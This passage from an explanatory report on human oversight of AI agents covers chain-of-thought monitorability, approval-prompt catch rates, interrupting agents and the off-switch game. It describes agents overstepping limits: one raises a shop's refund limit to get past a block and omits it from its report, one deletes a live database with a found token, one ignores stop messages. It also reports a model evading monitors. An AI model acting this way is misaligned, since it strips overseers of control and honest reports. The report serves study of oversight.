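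Graders presumably read a model's final report, since it is part of what the model delivers, so training rewards reports that make a good impression. Under the rule, training therefore pushes the model harder to make a good impression in the report, which most users rely on, than in its reasoning, which they rarely see.

### Monitorability in 2026

In March 2026, the evidence on whether a model's chain of thought can be trusted was encouraging. Researchers from OpenAI and three universities tested whether models can deliberately control their chain of thought, for example by answering a genetics question without writing "chromosome" in their reasoning. A model that can't do this would presumably also find it hard to keep a harmful plan out of the text. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded in 0.3% of cases when the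 reasoning was 10,000 characters long. An earlier model that had to avoid "XOR" used the word four more times after noticing that it had used it.

Six months later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra can control its chain of thought better and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The system card, a longer safety document quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease "substantial". When OpenAI pushed Astra to avoid detection in tests, it could sometimes evade the company's monitors. OpenAI thinks this risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. The overview adds that Astra violates safety restrictions less often than its predecessor, but its lower monitorability makes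 it harder to be sure of that improvement.

Some of the decline may come from the model's design. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which run the same layers of the network repeatedly, so the model can do more computation without producing text. Several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the design and taking it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Astra's developer to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

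In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), Pachocki and colleagues studied OpenAI's own models using two indirect measures of monitorability: how well a model solves problems without a chain of thought, and how well it can control the chain of thought it writes. Models that were better at predicting text, and some with changed designs, did better without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control. The March study had found that one form of reinforcement learning sharply reduced control, so the effect seems to depend on the kind of training. Pachocki and colleagues conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their chain of thought as they become more intelligent.

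The researchers acknowledge that both measures are imperfect. Инк, a Russian business magazine, notes that in some of the tests the models with more control over their reasoning were no better at getting past monitors. It adds that a smaller model that reasons at length can sometimes match a larger one that writes little, and that the smaller model is easier to monitor. But the smaller model needs more computing power, which creates commercial pressure against using it.

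The evidence no longer comes only from OpenAI. In May, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined the danger in *Loss of Oversight*, a report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues that drew on 25 expert interviews. In December, AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that its own tests of unreleased models indicate that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers agree not to exceed certain capability limits until they reach a milestone such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) mentions no other developer that has agreed. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI wants the criteria for passing the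 first limit to focus on monitorability.

### A useful signal that can mislead

People who want to preserve readable reasoning argue that monitoring it reveals things nothing else does. A log might show only that an agent opened a file, while the chain of thought shows why, such as to look for a password. Gizmodo reports that OpenAI says this monitoring has helped its researchers reduce misaligned behaviour.

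Sceptics reply that relying on a declining signal is dangerous. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the system card, predicts that within a year the chain of thought will very probably be inadequate for what developers now use it for. Readable reasoning can also persuade people who have no way to check it, as the explanations in Palod and colleagues' experiment did.

Suppose an agent misbehaves in 10 of 10,000 runs and its chain of thought reveals the misbehaviour in eight of them. A monitor that reads every run and never raises a false alarm will leave two bad runs among the 9,992 that look clean, or about 1 in 5,000. If a later model's chain of thought reveals only three of the ten, seven bad runs remain, or about 1 in 1,400. The monitor is still worth having for the three runs it catches, but a clean chain of thought is now much weaker evidence that the agent behaved well. A developer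 who hasn't measured the change will trust it too much.

A reviewer who sees an incriminating chain of thought has good reason to stop the action, but innocent-looking reasoning is weak grounds for approving one. Reviewers will still be tempted to approve on that basis, because nearly all the reasoning they read will look innocent.

### Checking one report

Suppose an online shop charged some customers £30 twice on Monday. The owner asks an agent to refund them and fix the fault. The agent later reports: "The bug double-charged 38 customers. I refunded all of them, £1,140 in total, and fixed the checkout. All tests pass."

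| Claim | Record to check | What the owner finds |
|---|---|---|
| 38 customers paid twice | The payment provider's list of Monday's charges | 38 customers with two charges each |
| The agent refunded all of them | The provider's list of refunds | 36 refunds, £1,080 in total |
| It fixed the checkout | The changed file | The payment button now switches off after one click |
| All tests pass | The times in the harness log | The tests passed at 10:42, and the agent edited the file again at 10:51 |

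The provider's records are the best place to start because they show where the money went and the agent did not write them. A reviewer can then use the log to trace the £60 difference to two refund calls that returned the message "card expired". The agent carried on after both.

The changed file shows that the agent made an edit, but not that the edit works. A customer who reloads the page might still pay twice, so the owner should place a test order and reload the page. The last claim may have been true when the tests ran, but it is not evidence about the final version. Running the tests again is quicker than working out whether the 10:51 edit could have broken anything.

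These checks all start from the report, so they cannot reveal anything it leaves out. To find omissions, the owner has to start from the log, hide the read-only steps, and account for each action that remains. Most are refunds, edits and test runs, but one is a change to the shop's account settings. After sixteen refunds, the provider refused the next one because it would have exceeded the shop's daily limit of £500, so the agent raised the limit to £5,000 and continued. The limit was there to protect the shop if a thief got into the account. The owner sets it back to £500 and requires approval for any future change to the account settings.

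## How often people catch a harmful action when asked to approve it

Requiring the owner's approval for changes to the shop's account settings protects the owner only if they refuse harmful changes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on how often people refuse harmful actions. Anthropic published it on 7 August, when the company announced that an automated reviewer would replace approval prompts by default in new Claude Code sessions on several plans.

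Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the evaluation measured. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Only the text of the prompt changed, so the dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

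The testers refused the command in 143 cases. That is a catch rate (the share of harmful actions that a reviewer refuses) of 13.6%. Given the same commands, the automated reviewer blocked 937, or 89%. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers refused only six that it allowed. The other cells follow by subtraction:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Automated reviewer blocked** | 137 | 800 | 937 |
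| **Automated reviewer allowed** | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| **Total** | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Combining human and software review would have helped little, because the testers rarely caught what the software missed. They refused about 5% of the commands that the software let through, compared with 15% of those it blocked. Stopping every command that either objected to would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

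Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The software's rate did not change. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people rather than track one person's attention over time. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start, which could explain part of the drop. Fatigue within the session can't explain most of the misses, since about five in six testers approved the command even when it came early.

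### Conditions that may have lowered the score

With 1,053 testers, the 13.6% figure is accurate to within about two percentage points for this test. It is less clear how well the figure describes people at work.

The testers had nothing of their own at risk. Someone who recognised a command that would wipe the disk could reasonably have approved it, because the disk belonged to a study. Developers say they relax in such settings. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Three of the interviewees said they pay less attention when the agent works in a controlled environment, and 82% of the survey respondents who answered questions about permissions were more likely to grant a request there. Low stakes don't affect the software's decisions, so the test conditions probably made the gap between the testers and the software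 look wider than it would be on a live system.

Anthropic also sells the automated reviewer and published the result to justify making it the default. The company makes the approval prompts that did so badly too, so it was not simply criticising a competitor's product. But its post does not list the dangerous commands or explain who chose them. If they resembled the cases that the reviewer's designers had in mind, the comparison was biased in the reviewer's favour.

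The experiment covered only decisions about commands, not payments, emails or plans. The post also doesn't give a false block rate (the share of harmless actions that a reviewer refuses) for either side of the experiment. That rate matters because a reviewer must also let harmless actions through, and software that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 commands.

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment independently. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison, a widely read commentator on coding agents, accepted its main point that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't produce safe behaviour. But he noted that the software still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he asked for more independent confirmation of a different claim in the post, about resistance to prompt injection.

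### Two tests in which people did better

The closest independent comparison is Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and shopping. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 served the goals the user had set and seven went beyond them. In one version, 34 participants had to allow or deny every action. They denied 60% of the overreaching actions and allowed 94% of the others.

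Only seven of the 34 people allowed a public post saying that the user was travelling, but 30 allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight. Many users might welcome that call, so some of the "misses" in this study reflect personal preference.

The second test was a browser game where players approved or denied a coding agent's commands against the clock. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed more than 40,000 runs. The average player missed a third of the threats, but players missed only 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes everything on the machine. About 7% approved every prompt. Others did well by refusing nearly everything. Only 21% caught every threat while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

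| Test | How common the bad requests were | Share refused |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: clearly dangerous commands | One per session, unannounced | 13.6% |
| Yan: overreach, with every action needing approval | 7 of 18 actions | 60% |
| Wauters: all threats | About 34% of commands | About 67% |
| Wauters: obviously destructive commands | Part of the same 34% | 88% |

The players had chosen to play a game about spotting threats, and many probably came from a programmers' forum that had discussed it, so they were not typical users. Still, the difference between 88% and 13.6% is too large for knowledge alone to explain, since most people who can read a command line know that deleting the whole disk is bad. The game players were looking for such a command, while Anthropic's testers were trying to finish a coding session. Danger is rare and unexpected in real work, as it was in Anthropic's test,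 but in real work the files matter. People may well catch a clearly dangerous command in their own project more than 13.6% of the time, but no study here has measured this.

### Why a 97% approval rate can be reasonable

Claude Code's users approve 97% of its prompts, according to the August post, up from the 93% that Anthropic reported in March. Anthropic sees such a high rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex, though it acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

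An approval rate alone doesn't show how often people catch harmful actions. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and its user should refuse 30 of them. A user who refuses exactly those 30 approves 97% of the requests. A user who refuses 30 at random also approves 97%, but catches only about one of the 30 that deserved refusal. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to know which requests the user should have refused, so planting a dangerous command is more informative than counting approvals.

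The rise in approvals from 93% to 97% is just as ambiguous. Refusals fell from seven in every hundred prompts to three. Users may have grown careless, but the agent may also have made fewer bad requests. The group of users who still see prompts has also changed, because Anthropic introduced auto mode in March and some users switched to it.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, but only 3% of requests to approve a single action. They don't approve everything, then, but these rates don't show whether they catch harmful plans. Rejecting a plan may often be a way to revise it, as in "good, but leave the database until last". A plan also comes at a natural pause, is written in ordinary language, and can be checked against what the user wants, whereas a prompt to run a command interrupts other work and requires the user to know what the command does.

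Even a careful person can approve a command that causes them to lose data if the prompt doesn't show what the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that weaknesses in user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 31 of those, the prompt showed the command but not its effect on the files, such as when it named a setup program but didn't show the code inside.

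In 80 of the 105 reports, the user had switched the prompts off, so they weren't asked to approve the action. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users had at some point bypassed them or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Half of the active command-line users had written a standing rule that allows certain shell commands, and many of these rules let the agent run any program in a given programming language, so it can do nearly anything. The 97% therefore describes only the prompts that people have left switched on.

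### What developers say about their own approvals

In Salerno and colleagues' survey of developers, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve them by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time, and Salerno and colleagues think the true share is higher. One interviewee said they had worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking alike, "so after that, I stopped caring". Another said "I'm not going to read anything" when describing a three-hour deadline.

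However, three quarters of the respondents say they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 64% say they look harder at unexpected ones. If they do, a command to delete the disk should have stood out in Anthropic's test. Respondents may overstate how careful they are, or the testers may have behaved differently because nothing was at stake, and surveys can't show which explanation is right.

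Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* to find out whether people who are careful with an agent's code are also careful with its actions. Among the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Reviewing code is an established professional habit, but a developer who reads every line of an agent's program can still approve the command that uploads it to a public website without checking it closely.

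Developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident involving agents, or of a worrying practice, were more likely to approve actions without close review. Of this group, 70% often did so for some type of action, compared with 43% of those who hadn't heard of one. Heavy users might both hear more stories and approve more requests, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. People who notice bad practice may also be more candid about their own. The study can't show that awareness causes carelessness, but it doesn't support the idea that frightening people with stories of incidents will make them read the prompts.

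In 48 of 77 comparisons by Wu and colleagues, developers who gave agents more autonomy also approved more actions without close review. None of the other 29 comparisons showed a reliable decrease, so the study found no sign that developers make up for giving agents more independence by studying the remaining requests more carefully. Close review is self-reported in all these figures, and skipping it may be sensible for requests that can do no damage.

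### Automation bias, habit and lost practice

Psychologists have several explanations for why people approve what they should refuse, and the remedies differ accordingly.

In automation bias, the proposal influences the person reviewing it. If an agent asks to delete a folder called "old_backup", the user starts by assuming the agent had a reason. Mitchell and colleagues also describe a related effect, anchoring, in which people agree with a system's decision more often if they see it before forming their own. Both effects can occur on the first prompt, so they could help explain why most testers approved the dangerous command even early on.

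People pay less attention to each request as they approve more of them. Somebody who has approved forty harmless requests has learned, correctly, that requests are usually harmless. Research on computer security warnings found the same effect long before AI agents existed. Mitchell and colleagues describe it in terms of fast, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. Routine decisions favour the fast kind, and people don't easily switch to the slow kind in the middle of a task. Nothing prompts them to switch when a dangerous command comes up for approval, because it looks just like the forty requests before it.

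The third explanation is that people lose the skill and knowledge they need to judge the action. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an "irony of automation". The more a system can do, the less its operator practises the work and knows about the system's current state, yet the operator must take over in the rare cases that the system can't handle. Suppose a bookkeeper has an agent reconcile the accounts every month for two years, and the agent then asks to write off £6,300 as a duplicate entry. When the bookkeeper did the work by hand, they would have remembered that this customer really does order twice in March, but now they don't, and they have had little recent practice at checking.

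The fast thinking and the irony need different remedies, because getting approvers' attention helps only if they still know enough to judge the request. The results of the browser game suggest that inattention is the main problem with obviously destructive commands. But a fully alert person could still misjudge the bookkeeper's request.

### Whether using agents erodes the skills that oversight needs

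Mitchell and colleagues argue that the second problem will grow. Oversight requires critical thinking, knowledge of the field and awareness of what the system is doing. People keep these abilities through practice, and overseers gradually lose them as agents take over the work that provides it. In the paper's phrase, "oversight degrades the overseer". Newcomers are worse off, because someone who has always had an agent write their code may never learn enough to recognise bad code.

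They also describe how the decline could reinforce itself. Developers often train and evaluate agents on signals from users, including approvals. If a tired user approves a confident summary that is easy to skim, and the developer counts this as success, training favours summaries like it, which make the next user less likely to look closely. This can happen without anyone intending it, as long as the data doesn't distinguish careful approvals from careless ones.

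The mechanism is plausible, but the paper proposing it is a position paper and reports no new experiment. The studies it cites mostly concern other kinds of automation or the use of chatbots. One found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, which does not show that a programmer becomes worse at judging an agent's commands. The drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's test is not evidence of lost skill either, because approvers would not forget what a deletion command does within one session. A proper test would follow the same approvers for a year or more and measure which harmful actions they can still recognise when they try.

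Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise partway through a long plan, and that agents are improving faster than people can adjust. This difference makes adapting harder, but doesn't show that people can't do it. Developers' willingness to reject plans could be an early form of adaptation, in which people stop checking commands and concentrate on decisions they are good at. They would still exercise judgment about goals, but might lose the ability to tell whether a particular command is safe.

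### Fewer prompts

Yan's study included two ways of asking for less of people's attention, and neither made them refuse more overreach.

In one setup, an AI model let eight harmless actions through and asked participants about the other ten, which included all seven overreaching ones. Participants refused 54% of the overreaching actions, compared with 60% for those who were asked about every action. In the other setup, participants first set a rule (allow, ask or never) for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. This cut the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but it stopped only 40% of the overreaching actions. After adjusting for the mix of actions, Yan estimates that this was 20 percentage points lower than when participants were asked about every action, with a 95% confidence interval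 from 8 to 32.

The rules did little because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140. When the assistant then asked about an overreaching action, they approved it two times out of three. For 56 of these requests, the participant had said before the task that the assistant should never do such a thing, but they still approved 24. For private information, "never" would have blocked two overreaching actions without hindering the task, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". They felt as much in control as everyone else.

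It is unclear why people who had set rules approved more than people who hadn't. Perhaps choosing "ask" made them feel they had already dealt with the risk. The study is also a weak test of fatigue, because 18 prompts take about two minutes and Anthropic's low figure came after 50 prompts. Cutting 200 prompts a day to ten might help even though cutting 18 to ten did not. But having few prompts doesn't by itself make people careful, and a rule protects them only where it decides in advance whether to allow the action.

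Salerno and colleagues warn against letting software learn from past answers and stop asking about whatever the user always allows, as some designers want. Someone who clicks "allow" forty times under a deadline is trying to finish, so those clicks don't show what they think of the forty-first request.

### Friction, rotation and planted tests

Deliberate friction makes approvers think before they can agree. Mitchell and colleagues suggest having people record their own view before they see the agent's, or answer a question such as which assumption the approval depends on. There is little evidence that this works for agents. In the comparison of such exercises for AI-written plans, the difference between the best and the worst was small. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspect "diffs", which show changes line by line, less often approved destructive commands and three other sensitive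 types of action without close review. People may check better when they have something concrete to check, but careful people may also be more likely to read diffs.

Friction also takes extra time on every request, even the harmless ones. Ten extra seconds on each of 100 prompts a day adds up to about 17 minutes, and by the second week most people would probably answer the question as automatically as they used to click. Friction makes more sense for the two or three actions a day that could do lasting damage. Mitchell and colleagues add that people may dislike systems that make them rely less on AI, so a company that lets its staff switch the friction off should expect them to do it.

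Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, rotation and sharing long tasks among several people to counter declining vigilance, but they cite no trial with people who approve agents' actions. Anthropic's figures suggest that even if a break restored a tired approver completely, they would only return to the early-session rate of 17% and would still miss five dangerous commands in six. A drawback of rotation is that the new person doesn't know what the agent has been doing for the past three hours. Rotating people back to doing the work unaided might be more valuable, since it would preserve the bookkeeper's knowledge of the accounts.

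The remaining remedy is to plant known bad requests among the real ones, as Anthropic did, and see who refuses them. This is the only remedy that measures whether the others work. A few planted requests can reveal a serious problem. Someone who catches 80% of bad requests would miss three planted ones in a row less than 1% of the time, while someone who catches 13.6%, as the testers did, would miss all three about 64% of the time. The harness has to discard every planted action, even if the person approves it.

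Planted cases might also make people more careful, but this is unsettled. The browser game suggests that people catch more threats when they expect them, though expecting threats also led many players to refuse safe commands. In the study of silent programming errors, the extra alertness after a visible failure seemed brief, so occasional planted cases might not keep people alert for long.

Mitchell and colleagues point out that planted tests are a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the results to rate staff. Once scores matter, people also learn to do well on the tests. If every planted request deletes a disk, approvers will soon recognise disk deletions but keep approving changed bank details.

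## Interrupting a running agent, and agents that stop to ask

A person can watch an agent work and stop it when something looks wrong, instead of approving each action. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that the developers oversee agents in four ways: setting limits beforehand, planning together with the agent, monitoring it in real time, and reviewing the finished work. Real-time monitoring spares people the approval prompts they stop reading, but it depends on their noticing trouble in time.

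### What people watch for and what a stop does

The person watching sees the trace as it grows, including the current action, the files that change and the agent's commentary. Reasons to stop the agent include an unfamiliar file name, a third attempt at something that has failed, and a search for a password. Salerno and colleagues found that how closely people watch depends on the risk, the complexity of the task, trust and time pressure. Several of their interviewees skip the agent's displayed reasoning because there is too much of it.

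Software can also monitor an agent and alert a person when something seems wrong. *CURA* (2026) describes such an alarm for agents that operate a computer. It combines four kinds of signal into a running total of risk, using a method called CUSUM (cumulative sum). Suppose an ordinary step scores 0.2 for risk, and the alarm adds each step's excess over 0.2 to the total. Steps that score 0.3, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.5 bring the total to 0.1, 0.5, 1.0 and 1.3. An alarm set at 1.2 goes off at the fourth step, although no single step was extreme. CURA's threshold comes with a statistical guarantee about false alarms, but not about catching harmful runs.

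Typing "stop" to a running agent only adds text to the conversation, and the model may read it late or ignore it. Summer Yue's agent, for example, kept trashing her email despite several such messages, until she ended its processes. A stop button should therefore act on the harness, which then refuses every further tool call and cancels the current one if it can. The model can still write text, but that text no longer triggers any actions.

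A stop also leaves work half done. If an agent is moving 1,200 customer records to a new system and the user stops it after 700, the records are split between two systems, and staff may not know which one to use. Letting it finish might have done less damage. Databases can avoid this by grouping changes into a transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all, but sent emails can't be undone. A good harness would offer both an immediate stop and a pause at the next safe point, then list what the agent has finished, left unfinished and handed to outside services, which may keep working after the agent stops.

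### Actions that finish before anyone can react

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a platform for rental businesses, in nine seconds. According to techyes' *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* (2026), the agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume with an access token it had found. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* adds that the hosting platform, Railway, let a single call wipe a volume and its backups without confirmation.

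Suppose somebody had been watching the screen. The nine seconds below come from the case, and the person's reaction times are assumptions:

| Time | Agent and platform | Person watching |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The agent sends the delete call | Is still reading the previous step |
| 2 s | The deletion is under way | Sees a new line appear |
| 5 s | The deletion is under way | Has read the command |
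| 9 s | The database and backups are gone | Realises that the volume holds live data |
| 11 s | The agent plans its next step | Presses stop |
| 12 s | The harness refuses the next call | Starts looking for another backup |

These reaction times are optimistic, since few people watch an agent that closely. Even stopping the agent at three seconds might not have prevented the deletion, because the agent needed to make only one call and the platform did the deleting.

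An interruption prevents the harm only if someone notices the problem, judges it and the stop takes effect before the action becomes irreversible. Sending an email may become irreversible in under a second. Copying a large customer database to an outside server may take an hour, so a stop after ten minutes would keep most of the data from leaving. The Social Science Research Council similarly concluded from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that people need enough knowledge, visibility and control to act before small divergences become serious failures.

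The useful time to interrupt the agent at PocketOS was when it hit the credential problem and began using a token that nobody had given it for the job. Once it had decided to delete the volume, only a hold before the deletion call would have stopped it in time. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage. The techyes item reports that PocketOS eventually recovered its data, but warns that some of the details come from the agent's own account.

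### How Claude Code's users supervise it

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) is the largest study of how people divide their effort between approving an agent's actions and interrupting it. It draws on Claude Code sessions, which Anthropic can follow from start to finish, and on a sample of 998,481 tool calls made through its public API, the interface that other businesses use to build on its models. Anthropic can see the API calls only one at a time. Claude did most of the classifying.

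| Measure | Newer users or simple tasks | Experienced users or complex tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code sessions with full auto-approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Claude Code turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |
| API calls that appear to involve a human | 87% (simplest tasks) | 67% (complex tasks) |

A turn starts when Claude begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. Anthropic interprets the first two rows as users changing strategy as they gain experience. In its view, new users approve each action and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

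That is plausible, but Anthropic points out that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input. Claude Code's default settings also pushed newcomers towards approving each action. The auto-approval figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. The comparison between experienced and new users is therefore partly a comparison between heavy users and everyone else.

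More interruptions don't necessarily mean that users catch more harmful actions. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). In 7% of cases users had already received enough help, in another 7% they wanted to take the next step themselves, and in 5% they had changed their requirements. Some of the corrections may have stopped something dangerous, but the study doesn't measure how often. The interruptions do show that experienced users, many of whom have switched approval off, still monitor the agent to some extent.

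Users often have little time to interrupt. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, so a user who looks away for a minute will often come back to a finished turn. The 99.9th percentile turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions per session dropped from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

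Claude also stops on its own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it does so more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupt it. The most common reason it stops is to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops are to get approval before acting. Anthropic interprets this pattern as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, and that features such as Plan Mode may affect the count.

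On the API, 80% of calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as an email to a customer. The figure for human involvement is probably too high. When Anthropic checked Claude's classifications by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. Claude may also have missed some involvement, such as reviews by a customer's staff that Anthropic can't see. Some of the riskiest calls were probably tests, not real actions. Nearly half of the calls were for coding, which is unusually easy to check.

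In a sample of nearly a million calls, 0.8% is about 8,000. The 73% applies to all calls, and the post doesn't give a separate figure for how many of those 8,000 had a person involved.

Anthropic concludes that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action, since this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company sells the agents that such a rule would slow down, but its data support this conclusion about approving every action. The data don't weaken the case for pausing only irreversible actions for approval, which would interrupt fewer than one call in a hundred.

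### Fewer bad actions, but little better at stopping them

The Anthropic study observed what users chose to do, so it can't show which kind of supervision works best. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) directly compared four strategies that differed in how the work was delegated and how closely the person was involved. In that study, 48 people supervised agents in a live web environment.

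The strategy affected how often people encountered a problematic action more reliably than how well they corrected one they could see. Agents took fewer problematic actions under plan-based strategies, but people's success at intervening did not improve as much. For example, if an agent goes wrong in 20 of 100 tasks and the user stops it in half of them, ten harmful outcomes remain. If planning halves the errors and the user still stops half, five remain, entirely because the agent made fewer errors.

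Participants' accounts suggest this happened because having a stop button was not enough. People intervened when the display showed, while the agent was running, that a risky moment needed their judgment. This fits the programming study by Dissanayake and colleagues, in which people's checks often couldn't expose the error. No strategy was best on every subjective measure, and 48 people across four strategies is too few to settle small differences. Still, the result favours spending effort on the plan and on marking the risky steps over asking people to watch more closely.

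### Why an uncertain agent gains by asking

An agent that recognises when it is unsure doesn't need somebody else to notice the risky moment. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a simple model to show when such an agent has a reason to let a person decide. In the model, a robot wants whatever is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. It can act at once without asking the human, or switch itself off, which has a value of 0. It can also propose the action and wait, and the human then either allows it or switches the robot off.

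Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3:

- Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 on average.
- Asking a perfect judge is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, because the judge blocks the action whenever it would do harm.

The robot gains 3 by asking, even though it gives up the power to act. The human's answer is information about whether the action is good, so the robot has a reason to ask even if it doesn't value obedience for its own sake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational human, asking is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

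People make mistakes. If the human judges correctly with probability r, whether the action is good or bad, asking is worth 0.7 × r × 10 − 0.3 × (1 − r) × 10, or 10r − 3. This exceeds 4, the value of acting without asking, only if r is above 0.7. Asking someone who is right 90% of the time raises the value to 6, while asking someone who is right 60% of the time lowers it to 3. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible for the car to offer the toddler an off switch.

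The same calculation shows the problem with approving by reflex. If a person approves a random 97% of requests, asking is worth 0.97 × 4 = 3.88, slightly less than the 4 from not asking. The testers in Anthropic's experiment refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. If a person refused bad actions at that rate and allowed every good one, asking would be worth about 4.4, a small gain. That gain would disappear if the person also refused more than about 6% of good actions.

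When the stakes are higher, the person must be right more often for asking to be worthwhile. If the bad outcome is worth −100 instead of −10, acting at once is worth −23, so an agent that can't ask should do nothing. Asking is worth 37r − 30, which beats doing nothing only if the person is right more than 81% of the time.

The paper has a general formula for a robot whose belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

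Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Δ is the robot's gain from waiting, compared with its best alternative. In the first term, π is the probability that the human allows the action, and E[π′] is how steeply that probability rises, on average, as the action gets better. The term is large when the robot is very unsure and the human's decisions depend closely on how good the action is. Pr(C) is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess, so the second term is what the robot would lose if the human overruled it at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the analysis to any belief and any pattern of human error, and found that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

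The argument relies on the robot judging its own uncertainty accurately. Suppose the true chance that the action is good is still 0.7, but the robot puts it at 0.99. It then calculates that acting is worth 9.8 and that asking someone who is right 90% of the time is worth 8.9, so it acts, although asking is actually worth 2 more. An underconfident robot waits when it should act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making a robot more uncertain than it should be reduces its value, and that the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from.

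The game is also much simpler than an agent's work, because it has only one decision and the human's answer is the only new information. If the robot could learn in other ways, it might have a reason to disable the switch, find out more and then decide for itself. The game also assumes that the robot's goal is to do what the human wants, which nobody can yet verify for a real agent. It explains why uncertainty can favour asking, but doesn't show whether a language model reasons this way.

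Developers instead train the behaviour directly. Anthropic puts Claude in ambiguous situations during training and reinforces pausing over assuming. Researchers have begun to test the skill. Sun and colleagues cite Ambig-SWE and Ask or Assume, which study how coding agents spot gaps in their instructions and ask about them. They also cite KnowU-Bench, which tests, among other things, whether an agent holds back after a user has said no. In April 2026 Anthropic wrote that there was still no rigorous standard way to compare how reliably different agents raise doubts.

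### A model that kept trying

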